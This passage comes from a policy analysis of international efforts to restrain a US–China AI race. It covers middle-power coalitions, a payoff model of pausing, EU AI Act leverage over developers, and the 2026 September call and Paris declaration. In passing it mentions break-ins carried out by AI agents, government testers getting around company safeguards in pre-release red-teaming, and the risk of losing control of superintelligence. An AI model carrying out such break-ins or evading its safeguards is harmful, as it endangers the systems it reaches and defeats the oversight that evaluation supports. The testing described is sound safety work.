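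The plan concentrates on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other critical systems. Governments may pay more for a trusted supplier in these areas, and Japan, South Korea and Europe already have useful industrial data. Public purchasing, on which EU authorities spend about €2 trillion a year, could provide the market. Brookings proposes that participating governments commit a share of their purchasing to trusted suppliers and open it to each other's companies. Countries would get access to shared computers and models based on what they contributed, and a supermajority would decide how to allocate the most important resources.

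Brookings estimates that this would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years and acknowledges that existing plans could provide only tens of billions. The members would still depend on American chips. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings suggests as a starting point, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors.

Modular sovereignty could make a US–China limit harder to keep because it is not a plan for restraint. Even if Noetra's chips were no faster than H100s, 27,500 of them could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 105 days. The United States and China would therefore need to worry about another capable outsider unless the project accepted their limits.

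On the other hand, countries with their own models and several suppliers could resist American pressure for longer. Pooling their AI capability might therefore help prepare a coalition that later wanted limits. Members would have to decide early whether they were pooling it to gain bargaining power or to join the race, because investors in a large computing cluster will want to use it.

*Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (Capri, 2026) suggests a less expensive route. Middle powers would build well-funded safety institutions, perhaps modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. They would share methods for testing AI and work with both superpowers, but align first with the American companies they depend on. This would do little to force restraint, but it could produce evidence that makes governments want restraint.

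### When would a state choose to pause?

All these strategies assume something about what Washington and Beijing want. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two states would stop racing out of self-interest. Each state chooses once between racing and pausing. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if *W* is 1. If control of superintelligence is lost, each state loses *C*.

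A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that it loses control. A pausing state puts safety first and never loses control of what it builds. If its rival also pauses, it is better off pausing as long as

$$C \;\ge\; \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)q \;-\; 1$$

Here *s*, the chance that the winner of a race stays in control, is 0.85. The rival's chance of winning if both pause is *q*, and σ measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

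Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If losing control would cost twice the value of a safe win, so that *C* is 2, the formulas give these payoffs to the state making the choice:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state pauses | 0.50 | −0.06 |
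| This state races | 0.45 | 0.13 |

Each state should do what it expects the other to do, whether that is pausing or racing, but both would be better off if both paused. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of "Trust". If *C* is below about 1.6, racing is better whatever the rival does.

| Position of the state | *C* needed to pause if the rival pauses | *C* needed to pause if the rival races |
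|---|---|---|
| Equal to its rival, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal to its rival, loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Behind, with a 12% chance of winning, winner takes all | 3.6 | 16.4 |

A state that is well behind is harder to persuade to pause, because it would probably lose everything if both sides did. This is a problem for Forethought's plan, because allies that help the United States extend its lead could make China less willing to accept a pause unless someone also guaranteed China a reasonable outcome.

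Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly believe losing control of AI would harm them. They point to expert warnings, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up in 2023. But Capri notes that Washington scrapped its institute in early 2025 and replaced it with a body that puts less emphasis on safety. He adds that the US AI Action Plan prioritizes making American AI technology dominant worldwide. Public concern has grown, and executives at leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September, but this is indirect evidence of what Trump or Xi would accept.

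The model leaves out much of the politics. It has only two players, each making one decision, and treats each country as a single actor with no elections or competing companies. The players can't adopt moderate safety measures or keep racing after one has built superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues expect additional players to make a pause harder to sustain, which is a reason for caution about new middle-power developers.

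The model also uses "pause" in an unusual sense, because one state still wins safely when both pause. The choice is therefore between careful and reckless development. A moratorium would delay the benefits for everyone, possibly for decades, and the model does not include the losses from that delay.

### What outside pressure would have to change

Sanctions would reduce the payoff to racing. In the equal, winner-takes-all contest, a government that does not worry at all about losing control has a *C* of zero. It would still do better to pause, whatever its rival did, if racing were certain to bring a penalty worth about a quarter of a safe win.

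If the US government valued a safe win at one year of national output, roughly $30 trillion, the penalty would have to cost it about $7.5 trillion, more than twice annual US exports. A government that expected permanent dominance would value winning much more, and the coalition probably could not impose a large enough penalty.

Middle powers could instead try to reduce the winner's advantage. If the losing side kept 30% of the prize, the harm from losing control needed for equal rivals to pause together would halve, from 1.6 to 0.8. Forethought's idea of superintelligence that cannot attack other countries might reduce the winner's advantage if it also protected China. Middle powers could help negotiate such a promise, but the United States and China would have to make it believable to each other.

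When *C* is 2, each state already prefers a shared pause but needs confidence that the other will not race. An outside state could provide some of that confidence by hosting inspections or checking training records. This would cost far less than imposing sanctions on two superpowers, but it would work only if both governments already took the danger seriously.

Middle powers might change how seriously the United States and China take the danger by publishing joint tests of dangerous capabilities and sharing reports of accidents. In the equal contest, a government whose estimate of *C* rose from 1 to 2 would pause if its rival paused, instead of racing. The evidence would have to convince both governments, because if it convinced only one, that government would have a reason to pause but its rival would still want to race.

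## Can outside governments influence AI companies directly?

A government that cannot influence the US or Chinese government can still put pressure on AI companies. This was rarely possible in nuclear arms control, because governments owned the weapons and had no foreign customers for them. Private companies build frontier AI, sell it around the world, rent data centres abroad and employ researchers in cities such as London and Tokyo. A country can set conditions on access to its customers, data centres or researchers without asking the US government first.

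But a company can always walk away, which limits what any one market can demand. Suppose a company expects to earn a profit of *M* in a market. Complying with the market's rules everywhere would cost it *K*, and creating a separate version of its product for that market would cost *k*. It will change what it does worldwide only if

$$K \le M \quad\text{and}\quad K \le k$$

Suppose *M* is $3 billion a year. Better testing of each new model might cost the company $100 million, far less than training a separate model for Europe, so it would probably test the model it sells everywhere. A demand to stop training larger models might cost it $20 billion. The company would then leave the European market, or sell an older model there and keep training larger ones elsewhere. A government can therefore use access to its market to get testing and disclosure fairly easily, but probably not a halt. If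 several governments adopted the same rule, *M* would be larger and they could demand more.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose "systemic risk". A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed that threshold or will cross it. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission could hear about a model before it is finished.

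The developer must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the serious risks it finds. It must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by then, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties. Its AI Office can demand documents. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For this, it can ask for access to the model and its source code. It can order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model in Europe. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $60 billion, the maximum is $1.8 billion.

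The notification duty is close to Daley's reference case, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs to each other. It covers American and Chinese developers that want to sell in Europe, and publishing the weights does not exempt a model of this size. But the Commission has to keep companies' secrets, so it could not simply pass an American notification on to the Chinese government. The Act also excludes military and national-security systems, and most research before a model reaches the market, so a laboratory that kept its best model for internal work could largely avoid the duty.

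AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks governments should use such laws before they negotiate new agreements. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on. He said the EU and the US government could already hold developers to account by enforcing European law and the laws against hacking, and that the threat of prison or fines in the billions would soon end irresponsible conduct. He may be right about conduct that is already illegal, but training a very large model is legal, so fines for breaking the AI Act would not prevent it.

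### Have companies changed what they do?

The clearest cases came before the AI Act's enforcement powers and concern products. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real people. The British regulator opened an investigation. Within days xAI had restricted the image feature, and Indonesia and Malaysia later restored access. California was also investigating, so foreign pressure was not the only cause.

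There is less evidence that the AI Act has changed frontier development. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

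The code gives a foreign regulator documents that it would otherwise have had to ask for. It is harder to tell whether the code also makes the companies test more, because several already had safety frameworks, and California has required large developers to publish such frameworks since January 2026. No company is publicly known to have trained a smaller model or postponed a training run because of European law.

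The EU may also face retaliation if it uses its powers, because a rule aimed at a company can turn into a dispute with that company's home government. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Such threats can make European governments cautious without changing their views on AI safety.

### Will companies keep products out of strict markets?

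EU regulation has already affected when and where AI companies release products. In 2024 Meta kept its new image-processing models out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, and their licence excluded European users. Apple delayed its AI features in the EU, citing competition rules. Google launched its chatbot Bard there about two months after the wider release in 2023, once it had dealt with questions from the Irish data regulator. Apple's and Google's products eventually arrived, which suggests that companies often use delay to bargain or to finish their compliance work. None of these disputes was mainly about the AI Act's rules on dangerous models, so they are only a rough guide to how companies would respond to those rules.

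A delayed release leaves European users and businesses without the product. The bigger problem for arms control is that the model still exists. If a developer trains a dangerous system and sells it only in America, Europe loses its influence as a customer and gains no protection against theft, accidents or military use. A model with published weights will reach Europe even if its licence forbids use there.

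The home government may also block foreign access to a company's product. According to Bharath Reddy, a researcher at the Takshashila Institution in India, Chinese officials have discussed with industry whether to restrict overseas access to advanced models. He writes in *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable* (The Indian Express) that the Trump administration has resisted calls to slow development. If either government wants a race, its companies need its permission to stop supplying the state, however much foreign customers pay them.

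### What foreign testers may see

No British law obliges an American company to let Britain's AI Security Institute test a model before release, so the institute depends on agreements with the companies. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed in principle to let governments test their models. Five months later, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute access before a release. By the end of 2024, the British and American institutes had jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The institutes warned in their reports on both tests that they had limited time.

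The two institutes' access has since deepened. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described giving them unreleased safeguards and versions of models with some protections removed. This makes it easier to find out what a model can do and which safeguards prevent it from doing so. British testers found ways around both companies' protections. In response, OpenAI changed its software and filters, and Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards. This is better evidence of influence than a signature, because a foreign government's staff found specific faults and the companies fixed them.

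This influence was easy to exert, though, because the companies wanted to know about the faults and could fix them without giving up a model. If the institute found something a company preferred not to hear, it could warn ministers but could not stop the release. The company decides which model the testers see, how long they have and often what they may publish, and it can end the arrangement.

The US government can also quickly cut off foreign access to a company's models, as it did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. A similar order could shut out British testers unless it made an exception for them. Foreign governments can examine an open Chinese model without anyone's permission, but only after the developer has published it.

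### The September call

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". It had 22 signatories because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. The original text, on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, contains three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
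2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. United Nations members should "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The call's wording is weaker than some news coverage suggested. The Jakarta Post described the leaders as urging binding measures. The call uses the word "mandatory", but it addresses that demand to companies and names no government that would make the tests compulsory. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, the call is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds.

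Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is generous, because that agency has inspectors and legal agreements with the states it inspects, whereas the proposal is only for governments to consider whether to create an institution.

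In the same article, Støre said that he and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, acted because representatives of AI companies had voiced concern about their own systems. At least some of the influence therefore ran from companies to governments. Other company announcements also came too early for the call to have caused them. The Straits Times lists a draft code of conduct from Microsoft on 14 September, a partnership on independent evaluation between Anthropic and Accenture on 18 September, and OpenAI's own safety proposals on the day of the call.

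### The Paris declaration

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought governments and companies together on 9 November. They produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which companies signed alongside governments. Unlike the September call, it contains promises by the developers. The full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has three parts.

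The first is about evaluation. Governments, researchers and developers promise to build a common framework for testing models and managing their risks, especially loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also promise to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository for them.

The second is about responsibility. The signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with oversight from those authorities and independent evaluation. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise the need to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

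The third is about warnings. Companies and governments will share information about serious cyber incidents and failures of control, and explore whether they need a new mechanism for this. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, who could tell them things a laboratory's managers would rather not disclose.

Official lists of the signatories conflict. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also names ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch government's list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI.

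The Dutch list is wrong about Japan. The Japanese government declined to join, and its chief cabinet secretary said on 10 November that it should not prejudge a particular approach, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). The list's nine governments are exactly France and the eight whose leaders attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), so someone may have confused attending with signing. Britain and Sierra Leone could also have signed later, because the declaration stayed open.

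The versions of the text also differ. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", but Canada's version leaves out "verification". None of the versions explains what anyone would verify, or how.

The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call. Google and Meta did not sign either, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Neither list includes xAI or any Chinese AI company.

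The table shows how some of the states that could matter most to a US–China agreement responded. For Paris, it uses the Canadian list except where the two lists conflict.

| State | Possible role | September call | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Supplies chipmaking machines | Signed | Signed |
| Norway | Hosts data centres | Signed | Signed |
| Singapore | Host and tester | Signed | Not listed |
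| United Arab Emirates | Hosts data centres | Signed | Not listed |
| France | Host, home of Mistral | Not an initial signatory | Signed |
| Britain | Tester | Not an initial signatory | Lists conflict |
| Japan | Supplies materials and equipment | Not an initial signatory | Attended but declined |
| South Korea | Supplies memory | Not an initial signatory | Not listed |
| Taiwan | Makes the processors | Not an initial signatory | Not listed |
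| India | Large market and host | Not an initial signatory | Not listed |

France's position on the September call has caused some confusion. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported afterwards that France had not signed it, and France is not among the 22 names published on 21 September. The Paris declaration cites the call as groundwork, but that does not amount to endorsing it.

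The Netherlands is the only main chip supplier to have signed both texts. Taiwan's absence may mean little, since the September call is addressed to United Nations members and Taiwan is not one. The absence of Japan and South Korea is more telling, because both could have signed. Britain had its own plans, as its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming presidency of the G20 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

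### Did Washington or Beijing respond?

The American and Chinese talks in the same weeks had one topic in common with both texts, the reporting of serious incidents. The September call did not cause this overlap, since American and Chinese officials discussed an incident channel on 20 September, the day before leaders published the call. The officials and the leaders were reacting to the same events, especially the break-ins by AI agents that companies had disclosed over the summer.

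The gap is wider on testing. Under the two texts, independent evaluators would examine models, while Washington and Beijing have only agreed to talk. Reddy thinks the new dialogue might cover common evaluation methods, since China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 supports cooperation on them. That framework was published on 14 September, also before the call. It recommends that developers validate safety during training but does not require it, according to The Indian Express.

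Neither government is publicly known to have accepted any of the call's demands. Two days before the call, Trump promised not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, and according to Reddy, he rejected international cooperation on AI in his General Assembly speech that week. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, which suggests that the US government wanted to hear what was going on, but it signed nothing there.

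Six days later, Japan joined nine other countries, including the United States and Britain, in issuing a declaration on protecting AI supply chains from hostile actors, according to Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security*. Japan was therefore willing to join an American text aimed at China in the same week that it held back from a French text on safety. This makes it seem less likely that chip suppliers such as Japan will use their position to restrain both the United States and China.

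### Do companies only sign what costs them little?

Much of the Paris declaration supports that suspicion. Developers promise to help independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company could reasonably read this as permission to go on as before. The promise to shut models down covers only those within the developer's control, which excludes copies that other people have downloaded. The commitment to strict national standards adds little, because many countries have no such standards for frontier models, and companies in the EU must obey the law whether they sign or not.

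The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* likewise said it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The declaration sets no risk limit at which a signatory must stop training, and no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments.

Still, if signing had no downside, Google and Meta would have had little reason to stay out. They may have worried about legal liability, annoying the US government, or giving critics a standard to hold them to. What happened to an earlier set of promises would justify that last worry.

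At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one before Seoul, but about a dozen companies had by the deadline. Some would probably have done so anyway, but the promise probably had some effect because it set a deadline. Since the Seoul promises came first, the French presidency overstated what was new about Paris when it described the summit as the first time companies had made such commitments to an international response.

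Getting the companies to keep their promises was harder. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish safety information until weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promise it had made in Seoul, which Google denied. The parliamentarians could embarrass the company but had no way to make it publish sooner. The EU's code of practice and California's law later turned much of what companies had promised in Seoul into duties that regulators can enforce.

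The Paris promises could develop in the same way, starting with the shared repository. Outsiders can check whether a company has put its test results there, and a government could later make publication a condition of selling in its market. By the formula above, companies would probably accept that, but they would be much less likely to accept a rule that stopped them from training the next model while their competitors continued.
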